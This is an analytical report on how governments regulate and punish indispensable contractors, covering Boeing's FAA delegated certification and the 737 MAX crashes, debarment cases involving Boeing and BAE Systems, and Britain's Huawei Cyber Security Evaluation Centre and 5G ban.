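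## Boeing and BAE Systems: certifying and punishing a contractor that cannot be replaced

Nuclear regulators in Japan and France relied heavily on evidence from the companies they regulated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aircraft safety regulator, goes further and lets Boeing employees make many safety decisions on its behalf. Boeing and its European rival Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners, and Boeing also builds tankers, fighters and satellites for the US armed forces.

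BAE Systems matters about as much to Britain, building the country's nuclear submarines and assembling its Typhoon fighters. Both companies continued to win government contracts after admitting that they had deceived the US government. Boeing had deceived it about an airliner model that crashed twice, and BAE about its anti-bribery controls.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A new airliner needs three certificates. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA let Boeing do certification work for all three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

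Boeing employees known as authorised representatives examine designs, witness tests and decide whether the results meet the FAA's rules. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA while they do this work. The FAA can reverse their findings or withdraw the company's authority at any time.

Suppose Boeing redesigns a flight control computer. It sends the FAA a plan for showing that the computer meets each rule, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, a representative employed by Boeing reviews the company's analysis and signs the approval, and FAA engineers may never examine the analysis. These representatives used to deal directly with the FAA, but under the present system, which the FAA adopted in 2005, they report to a certification unit inside Boeing that deals with the FAA.

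The same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it on the FAA's behalf, according to an inspector general's report quoted by World of Aviation. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress, and it appears in the 2020 *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

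### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012, under heavy pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It put larger engines further forward on the 737, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions.

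The FAA treated the MAX as a new version of a design it had first certified in 1967, so the aircraft did not have to meet every later safety rule. One of those rules required a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing argued that the system would cost too much for the safety it added, and the FAA granted an exception.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. In June 2013 its staff decided not to emphasise MCAS as a new function, because emphasising it could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the decision.

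The committee found three more cases in which representatives kept important information from the FAA or failed to pass it on. One concerned a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the result.

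In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at lower speeds and move the tail much further. The FAA official who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had mentioned them (Insurance Journal, 2020). But the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked over a wider range. The same year, an authorised representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and how it would respond to false sensor data. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. In September 2016 the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing.

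Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group did not learn how much the MCAS software had changed, and its final report on MAX training did not mention MCAS. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Delegation was only part of what went wrong. The technical pilots dealt with an FAA group that was making its own decision, so they could have misled it even if the FAA had delegated nothing. And the flight-test staff had information that their colleagues needed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. Most of these failures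 did not require anyone to break the rules, so stricter enforcement of the same rules would probably not have prevented them.

Experts disagreed about whether the FAA should have certified the MAX as a new aircraft. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked many of them and reported that all thought a new certificate would have made no difference to safety. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because it would have required modern safety features that the 737 lacked. He was probably right about one of those features, the alerting system. A new certificate would not have made anyone more candid about MCAS, though it might have prompted the FAA to ask more questions.

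### The two crashes

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could pull it back up, but after five seconds MCAS reset and pushed it down again, repeating this for as long as the false reading lasted.

This happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had malfunctioned the day before, when a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had saved the previous flight.

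In late November the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit of 0.1 for airliners. It had already ordered airlines to update their flight manuals with a procedure for countering the nose-down commands. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months. Even while the FAA was testing the redesigned software, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted, according to a Senate Commerce Committee staff investigation.

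### The 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it illegal to put undue pressure on authorised representatives or interfere with their work. It gave the FAA a say in who becomes a representative and required the agency to assign its own safety advisers to talk to representatives directly, which partly restored the contact they had before 2005. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can control the aircraft in a safety-critical way without a command from the pilots.

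Congress also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. The new law kept delegation but required large manufacturers to set up formal systems for finding and managing safety risks. The FAA would approve and monitor these systems.

The FAA's fines for undue pressure were small. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing settled two cases of alleged pressure on its representatives for $1.21 million. The new law allows larger penalties, but in February 2022 the two Democrats who had led the House investigation complained to the inspector general about the FAA's "reluctance to consider civil enforcement actions" against Boeing or the individuals responsible (DeFazio and Larsen, 2022).

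After December 2022, the law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew alerting system, and Boeing had not finished certifying its two remaining versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10. Its chief executive said in 2022 that the company might cancel the 737-10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. Congress lifted the deadline that December. In return, Boeing had to make other safety improvements to the MAX, including aircraft already in service. But a smaller manufacturer would have had much less chance of getting Congress to change the law.

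### Production limits and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing workers had removed the panel to make a repair and reinstalled it without the bolts that held it in place. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design, so reforming the FAA's certification of designs could not have prevented it.

The FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month and put more inspectors in its factories. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*) and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

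The FAA could use the production limit as a penalty because airlines kept the aircraft they already had and went on receiving new ones, while Boeing lost the extra income from faster production. Holding output at 38 a month instead of 47 would mean 108 fewer aircraft a year, but it is uncertain whether Boeing could have built them. In October 2026 Boeing said it would need until 2027 to show that it could sustain 47 a month, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). The company had delivered 367 of its 737s in the first nine months of the year and expected to miss its target of 500.

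The FAA returned to Boeing, in stages, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025, which freed FAA inspectors to watch earlier stages of assembly. The agency had also renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years from June 2025.

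After eight months, the FAA had found that production quality was comparable in the weeks when Boeing issued airworthiness certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. It let Boeing resume issuing them for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Alternating the weeks was a good way to compare the two sets of inspectors, because both saw aircraft from the same factories during the same months. The main weakness is that Boeing's representatives knew the FAA was comparing them with its own staff, and they may become less careful now that the trial is over. The result is also weak evidence about delegated design work, because checking whether a finished aircraft matches an approved design is much easier than judging whether new software is safe.

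The FAA has been more cautious about design. It certified the 737-7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. According to the FAA (2026), the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other novel or safety-critical features. It required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and a part that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine. Boeing (2026) announced in October that the 737-10 had been certified after nearly 1,000 test flights.

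Inspectors remain in the factories. In November the FAA added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, but Boeing still had to pass an audit before delivering aircraft from the new line there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that the aim was "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process", not to soften the rules for Boeing.

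### Budgets, lobbying or dependence?

Delegation is much older than America's dependence on Boeing. Federal aviation agencies used private individuals to inspect and test aircraft in the 1920s, when there were many manufacturers. By 2021 the FAA had given 13 companies, including makers of engines and electronics, authority to certify designs, so Boeing's irreplaceability is not the only reason it delegates.

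Lack of money explains more. In 2021 the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff and $260 million a year to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners, had about 40 employees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to do both certification and oversight. To take back all the work it had delegated, the FAA would have needed many more staff, and it would have had to recruit many of them from Boeing and its suppliers.

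Lobbying helps explain why Congress and the FAA expanded delegation. The present system began as a 1998 recommendation from a committee the FAA had set up to get the industry's views. Congress encouraged more delegation in 2012, and did so again in 2018 even though the inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA did not know how many staff it needed to supervise delegated work. Industries whose firms are easy to replace also lobby for lighter regulation.

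The strongest evidence for dependence comes from decisions about Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for the 787. After the Lion Air crash, the agency left the MAX in service despite its own alarming estimate of the risk. Regulatory capture could also explain both decisions, and the committee thought it did. Congress removed the FAA's official duty to promote aviation in 1996, but in a 2020 draft survey many of the agency's safety staff still thought their leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals.

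The FAA still grounded the MAX once people had died. The grounding cost Boeing more than $18 billion, by the company's own January 2020 estimate. Dependence on Boeing may have delayed the FAA's decision, but it did not stop the agency from acting against an unsafe aircraft. Dependence had a clearer effect on how governments punished Boeing and BAE for dishonesty.

### How US debarment works

An American agency can exclude a company from new contracts by suspending it while an investigation or court case is under way, or by debarring it, usually for no more than three years. Either exclusion normally applies to every agency in the executive branch.

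A conviction for fraud, bribery or false statements is grounds for debarment, but the agency can also act on other evidence of serious misconduct. It must give the company a chance to respond. The official in charge then considers whether the company reported the offence, cooperated, disciplined the people responsible and improved its controls. Even when grounds for debarment exist, the official need not debar a company that can now be trusted to act responsibly.

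The head of an agency can waive an exclusion for a compelling reason, but must state the reason in writing. The Pentagon's rules list reasons such as urgency, the needs of national defence and the lack of any other supplier. A company that cannot be replaced therefore has a strong claim to a waiver under the rules as written. Agencies can also exclude a supplier as a security risk under separate laws, which the Pentagon used against the AI lab Anthropic in 2026.

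### Boeing's suspension in 2003

In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space-launch units after finding that Boeing had thousands of pages of confidential documents from Lockheed Martin when the two companies competed for rocket contracts in 1998. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed.

The rest of Boeing could still bid for government work. Even the suspended units received some new business, because the Air Force found compelling reasons to waive the suspension for particular launches, including one for a GPS satellite. The Air Force lifted the suspension in March 2005, after 20 months, when Boeing agreed to stricter ethics controls and outside oversight. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle claims over the documents and, separately, over recruiting an Air Force purchasing official who was handling its contracts.

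The waivers weakened the suspension, but it was still a substantial penalty. The Air Force could impose it because Lockheed had a rocket that could carry most of the same satellites. The Air Force lost that choice of supplier in December 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed merged their government launch businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, with the Pentagon's support. The Pentagon valued having two types of rocket more than having two competing owners. It did not certify another company, SpaceX, to launch its most important satellites until 2015.

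### The BAE inquiry that Britain stopped

In 2004, Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating BAE's arms sales to Saudi Arabia. It suspected that BAE had made corrupt payments to win and keep contracts under Al-Yamamah, a huge programme of aircraft sales from the 1980s onwards. In 2005, when investigators demanded details of payments to agents, BAE urged the attorney general to stop the inquiry in the public interest, warning that it would damage relations with Saudi Arabia. The attorney general and the office's director, Robert Wardle, consulted ministers and then let the inquiry continue.

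In 2006, when the investigators prepared to examine Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism and to abandon talks on buying Typhoon fighters from BAE. The British ambassador told Wardle that lives in Britain were at risk, and the prime minister, Tony Blair, asked the attorney general to reconsider. On 14 December Wardle ended the Saudi part of the investigation. His office said it had given no weight to commercial interests or the national economic interest.

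Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision. In April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully by giving in to the threat without doing enough to resist it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously overturned that ruling in July. The judges accepted that Wardle had reluctantly put public safety ahead of the prosecution, and held that the law left that choice to him. Baroness Hale agreed with the result but found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official had felt obliged to yield to a threat.

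The campaigners also relied on the OECD convention's ban on weighing economic interests or foreign relations in bribery cases. The Lords did not settle whether Wardle had complied with it, because he said he would have made the same decision either way. This left a large gap in the convention. Prosecutors cannot lawfully drop a case because a foreign customer threatens to cancel an order, but they may be able to if the customer also threatens security cooperation, as Saudi Arabia did.

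BAE's importance to Britain was not the official reason for stopping the inquiry. The government had let the inquiry continue when BAE argued mainly that it would harm relations with its customer, Saudi Arabia, but stopped it after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence. Britain's dependence on Saudi Arabia therefore explains the decision better than its dependence on BAE. The two are hard to separate completely, because the Saudis also threatened to pull out of the fighter deal. Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in September 2007.

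### The American settlement

The US Justice Department opened its own investigation in 2007. On 1 March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the US government, including about its efforts to prevent bribery, and paid a fine of about $400 million. It also agreed to an independent monitor for up to three years. In Britain it admitted only to keeping poor accounting records of a radar sale to Tanzania and agreed to pay £30 million, most of it for the benefit of Tanzanians.

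The charge mattered because European Union rules at the time generally required public buyers to exclude companies convicted of corruption. US prosecutors told the court that the offence BAE was pleading guilty to was unlikely to trigger mandatory exclusion. American agencies could still have debarred BAE for making false statements, but did not.

Stevenson and Wagoner calculate that BAE won more than $6 billion in US contracts in the year after its plea, but their figure of $6.62 billion is for fiscal year 2010, which began five months before the plea. If awards in that fiscal year and the next were spread evenly within each year, BAE won about $5.5 billion in the 12 months after the plea, so the correction does not weaken their point much.

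Contracts are revenue and a fine comes out of profit, so comparing BAE's fine with the value of its contracts is misleading. The fine was 6% of BAE's US awards in fiscal 2010. If BAE made a 10% profit on those awards, the fine would have cost it about seven months of that profit. That is a serious penalty, though far smaller than losing the contracts.

Debarring BAE would also have raised a question of fairness. The Justice Department said that none of the criminal conduct involved BAE's American subsidiary, which had its own headquarters in Maryland. An agency could have excluded only the British parent, which would have done less harm to the US armed forces but left the parent with most of its American income.

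### Too big to debar

Stevenson and Wagoner argue that fines like BAE's have become a cost of doing business. Few companies get caught paying bribes abroad, and those caught usually earn more from the contracts than they pay in fines. A company can recover from a large fine much more easily than from losing all government work for a couple of years, and in 2009 BAE earned more than 95% of its revenue from defence.

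Stevenson and Wagoner give several reasons why officials avoid debarment. Agencies do not want to lose a favourite contractor, and fewer bidders mean higher prices. Workers may lose their jobs, and companies may become so afraid of breaking the law that they avoid legitimate business in poor countries. Stevenson and Wagoner accept that some of these harms are real, but argue that they would shrink over time, because the government would seldom have to debar companies if the threat made them behave.

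Boeing's suspension in 2003 supports their remedy of more suppliers, because the Air Force could turn to Lockheed. But the launch market shows how hard it is to keep suppliers separate. The Pentagon backed a merger of the only two companies that could do the work, and did not certify another supplier until about eight years later. Creating a new supplier of submarines or large airliners could take even longer and cost far more than any single fraud.

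Critics can reply that debarring BAE to frighten other companies would have been improper, because the rules do not allow agencies to exclude companies as punishment. By the time a case ends, the managers responsible may have left and the company may have better controls than its rivals. In that case, excluding it deprives the government of a useful supplier without protecting anyone. The procurement scholar Steven Schooner, whom Stevenson and Wagoner quote, compared barring a key contractor to "cutting off one's nose to spite one's face".

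An outside monitor may also protect the government better than debarment. A debarred company has no further contracts on which to prove itself, and the government may have nobody watching what it changes. A monitor can read the company's internal records, interview staff and report whether the new controls work. A monitor therefore seems the better choice for a company that the government will have to use again, but only if the monitor is independent and the government is prepared to act on bad reports.

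### The 737 MAX prosecution

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance controls. The company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead, and a criminal fine of $243.6 million.

That fine only equalled the Justice Department's estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so it was too small to deter a company that thought it might escape detection. The grounding and the compensation cost Boeing much more and gave it a better reason to be honest, but it would have faced neither if the aircraft had not crashed.

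The Justice Department had Boeing report on its own progress instead of requiring an independent monitor. It reasoned that the deception was not widespread and had not involved senior managers.

The Alaska Airlines panel blew out two days before the agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce adequate controls against fraud. That July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept a monitor for three years. A conviction would have given agencies clear grounds to debar Boeing.

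Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024. He objected to a diversity requirement in selecting the monitor and to how little control the court would have over the monitor's work. Many of the victims' families had opposed the agreement because they wanted a trial and heavier penalties.

The court scheduled a trial for June 2025, but in May the department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. Boeing promised more than $1.1 billion, including the second fine, the $455 million for safety and compliance, and $444.5 million for the families. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. In March, President Trump had announced that Boeing would build the Air Force's new F-47 fighter. That contract shows how much the government still relied on the company, though it is not evidence that prosecutors took this into account.

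The department argued that the agreement guaranteed money and reforms that a trial might not produce. O'Connor did not agree that the agreement served the public interest, and he criticised the decision to let Boeing use a consultant. But he concluded that he had no power to make the government prosecute, and he dismissed the case on 6 November 2025.

Boeing therefore avoided both a conviction and a monitor, even though it had broken the promises it made in 2021. The case is a poor test of whether monitors work better than debarment, because the government used neither. FAA inspectors still watch Boeing's factories every day, but their job is to check the aircraft and the company's safety practices. The consultant has to judge whether Boeing now has adequate safeguards against deceiving the FAA again.

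## Huawei in Britain: security-cleared engineers inside a supplier's code

British telephone and broadband companies had come to rely on equipment from Huawei, China's strategic champion. BT chose Huawei for a major network upgrade in 2004, and Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky later signed contracts, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. HCSEC is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearances searched Huawei's products for weaknesses that an attacker could use to spy on British networks or shut them down.

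Like the Boeing employees who act for the FAA, these engineers worked for the company they were checking. But Boeing's representatives can approve a design, while the engineers at Banbury could only report what they found.

### On Huawei's payroll, working for GCHQ

The centre opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned it and paid all its costs. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, guided the centre's work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The engineers needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

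In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether engineers employed by Huawei could be independent enough of its headquarters. It recommended that GCHQ employ them instead or, at least, that the government oversee them more closely. The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the arrangement and kept the engineers inside Huawei (UK Government, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013). One reason was that Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder for outsiders to get full access to its products. Darroch also worried that taxpayers could face legal claims if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers.

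He did accept that the centre needed closer supervision, so the government created the Oversight Board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. By 2020 the other members included two managers from Huawei's British business, the head of the centre, officials from the NCSC and several government departments, and security executives from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle disagreements. The board reported to the National Security Adviser every year and published its reports.

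The board also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year. Auditors with security clearances checked whether Huawei's headquarters was using budgets, staffing, purchasing or access to equipment to influence the engineers. Their first audit found that Huawei had been setting the engineers' bonuses without consulting the centre's managers. They also found that in 2019 Huawei received three reports about low-impact faults before the NCSC or the operators did. In 2020 Huawei missed the agreed delivery dates for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested.

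None of this convinced the board that Huawei was undermining the centre. But the auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work or whether the arrangement was a sensible way to manage the risk. A good audit therefore meant that Huawei was not interfering with the engineers, but it did not show that Huawei's equipment was safe.

The centre's staff grew from 21 in 2013 to 30 by early 2016 and 38 at the end of 2018, then levelled off at 39. Huawei had about 170,000 employees in 2015. The need for clearance made hiring very slow. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and made 12 offers, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*. Nine people accepted, but one dropped out before starting. Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. In 2017 three people who had already started work under escort failed their vetting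 and had to leave.

### What the engineers did

The engineers ran two main kinds of test. In a product evaluation, they examined one piece of equipment by itself. In a solution evaluation, they recreated part of an operator's network, where possible with the operator's real settings, and looked for ways to attack it. They completed five product evaluations in 2014 and 42 in 2019, and about four of the more demanding solution evaluations in each of those years.

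Huawei's software was far too large for a few dozen people to read line by line, so they wrote their own tools to scan it for likely faults. They worked with the NCSC and the operators to prioritise products that were widely used, exposed to attackers and able to cause serious damage if they failed. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

Huawei made this harder by supplying different versions of the same product. In 2019 the engineers had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network, because Britain's four mobile operators did not all use the same software.

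### Binary equivalence

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the string of ones and zeros that a machine runs. The engineers at Banbury could inspect Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. *Binary equivalence* is the check that a binary was built from the source code the engineers inspected.

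Suppose the engineers have inspected all 1,000 source files for a broadband device. They compile the files themselves, using the same tools and settings as Huawei, and compare the result with the binary in an operator's network. If the two differ only in the few bytes that record when each was compiled, the engineers know that the network is running the software they inspected.

If 40,000 bytes differ and nobody can explain why, the cause might be an untidy but harmless build process, an outdated component with a known flaw, or a hidden password. Even if the engineers found nothing wrong in the 1,000 files, they cannot tell the operator that its device is safe, because it may be running different code.

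Inspecting source code can be useful even without binary equivalence, because engineers who find a flaw can test for it on real equipment. But without that equivalence, finding no flaw is almost no evidence that the network is secure, and a government that wants assurance needs to be able to rely on such a finding.

Even a perfect match does not show that the software is well written. It also cannot rule out hidden instructions if the supplier provides the compiler, because a tampered compiler could add the same instructions to both binaries.

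The centre first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence in 2011 but failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The centre's engineers had therefore worked from incomplete source code for most of the centre's first seven years.

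The full code also showed that Huawei itself could not reliably turn the same source into the same binary. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the HCSEC Oversight Board described build machines cluttered with remnants of earlier work, and outdated tools that could produce different results from the same code. After much work, Huawei and the centre managed to build one product, for broadband networks, repeatably. No British operator could use that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

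By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. Huawei promised to make binary equivalence possible for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for Britain instead of changing how it normally built software.

### From confidence to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in each of its first three annual reports that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". By the third, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board knew that Huawei had supplied incomplete source code and could not build its products repeatably. A year earlier, it had also reported that Huawei's code fell below good industry practice and that the centre's initial work on binary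 equivalence "shows promise". The first attempt at binary equivalence had failed five years before that report. The board disclosed many of the problems, but its early confidence is hard to justify.

In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board changed its conclusion, writing in its *Annual Report 2018* that it could now give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. One reason was that nobody could trace the inspected source code through to the software in the networks. The other was that some Huawei products contained third-party software that was important for security and would lose its existing support in 2020. Huawei planned to keep many of those products in service for longer.

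The March 2019 report was much harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The engineers had compared two releases of the software for a 4G base station. The older release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common component for encrypted connections, in four versions. The newer one had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006, which an attacker could have looked up.

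They also counted how often the software used unsafe commands for copying data in memory, which can let an attacker overwrite parts of a program. On one circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, more than 600 of roughly 5,600 memory-copying commands, or about 11%, were unsafe. In some places Huawei's programmers had given an unsafe command the name of a safe one, so anyone skimming the source code would have seen the safe name. The oversight board thought that some programmers might be trying to hide bad practice instead of fixing it.

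Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it developed software. The board welcomed the money but said Huawei had not explained how it would spend it. Huawei also presented two versions of a plan for repairing the 4G base station, and the NCSC found neither credible.

In September 2020 the board disclosed that the centre had found a vulnerability of "national significance" during the previous year. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In this case it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect its networks first.

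The same report described critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines, although the board did not say whether these included the vulnerability it had kept from Huawei. British operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but in doing so added a command that could switch off some of the product's other defences.

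The engineers found no evidence that China had planted any of these weaknesses. In both 2019 and 2020 the NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and it knew of nobody who had exploited the 2019 flaws in Britain. Darroch's review had also attributed the early vulnerabilities to mistakes in design and programming.

This is good evidence about the faults that the engineers examined, and it fits the general untidiness of Huawei's code. It cannot rule out interference, because the centre lacked the complete source code for years and could later match it to only a few products. A deliberate weakness can also look like a mistake, and criminals or a hostile government could exploit either just as easily.

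### Faults the centre could not make anyone repair

The centre could not order Huawei to change its products or stop an operator from using them. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite the problems the engineers had found, intending to move to a version the engineers could evaluate. It had not done so by the time of the 2018 report. The Oversight Board had no power over purchasing either, and left operators to manage the risks in their own networks.

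Huawei could also dispute the findings. It rejected a 2016 report from the centre on the company's poor control of its source code and build tools. Two years later the engineers found the same problems across Huawei's products.

The NCSC had more influence. It believed that in an extreme case it could direct Huawei on how to repair equipment already in Britain. It did so once in 2019, but did not think this was a sustainable way to manage a supplier. After the broadband flaws were discovered, it required Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei replaced a significant amount of the code but not all of it, and when the board published its 2020 report, the two sides had not agreed a date for the rest.

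Repairs to equipment already in the networks were slow too. Huawei and the operators started replacing the ageing operating system 18 months after the NCSC discovered it. They had dealt with 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to fix.

In 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, but the engineers saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software. Fixing a fault for British customers was much cheaper than changing how programmers worked across a global company, and Britain was probably too small a market to force that larger change.

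### The 5G decision

In January 2020, ten months after the board reported the serious defects, the British government decided to let Huawei supply parts of the country's 5G networks. It advised operators to keep "high-risk vendors" out of the network core, which controls the rest, and to limit their share of other equipment to 35%. Each such supplier also needed a security plan overseen by the NCSC. Only Huawei had one, and the Banbury centre was an essential part of it.

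The government reversed this decision less than six months later, after the United States tightened its sanctions. American restrictions from May 2019 had limited Huawei's access to US technology, but the company had stockpiled parts and could replace many of them with its own designs. On 15 May 2020 the US government extended the restrictions to chips that Huawei designed itself. Factories anywhere in the world now needed a US licence to make them for the company if they used equipment based on controlled American technology.

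The NCSC considered how Huawei might respond. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' chips, but this would be risky, and its record gave the NCSC little confidence that it would do so safely. Or it could try to make chips without American technology, which would normally take decades. Any equipment it produced that way would be made with new and untested tools, and the engineers at Banbury might never be able to vouch for it.

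The centre was also on the US sanctions list because it was part of Huawei's British business, so Huawei could not lawfully send it affected products or designs without a licence. Darroch had kept the engineers inside Huawei to protect their access, but this arrangement now threatened that access. In November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

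On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision. Its reports had influenced the NCSC's view of Huawei's competence, but the defects they described had not persuaded the government to exclude Huawei from 5G in January. American officials had also been pressing Britain to exclude the company, so the technical arguments may not fully explain the change.

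Britain's dependence on Huawei affected how the government carried out the ban. The NCSC thought equipment made under the new sanctions was risky enough to justify keeping it out of Britain entirely. But there were so few other suppliers that doing so would have seriously harmed the security and resilience of British networks. Huawei offered to reserve enough equipment and spares to supply two British operators for five years.

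### The 2021 Act and the removal timetable

The limits on Huawei were official advice to operators until the Telecommunications (Security) Act became law in November 2021. The Act let ministers order operators to restrict or remove equipment from any supplier the ministers considered a threat to national security. An operator that disobeyed could be fined up to 10% of its turnover. The Act also gave operators new security duties, whichever suppliers they used, and made the communications regulator, Ofcom, responsible for enforcing them.

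In October 2022 ministers used these powers to issue a legal direction to 35 operators. It required them to remove Huawei equipment from their network cores by the end of 2023 and kept the existing deadline of the end of 2027 for removing it from 5G. Some Huawei equipment can stay in other parts of their networks, such as fixed broadband, so Britain will still rely on the company's support after the equipment is removed from 5G.

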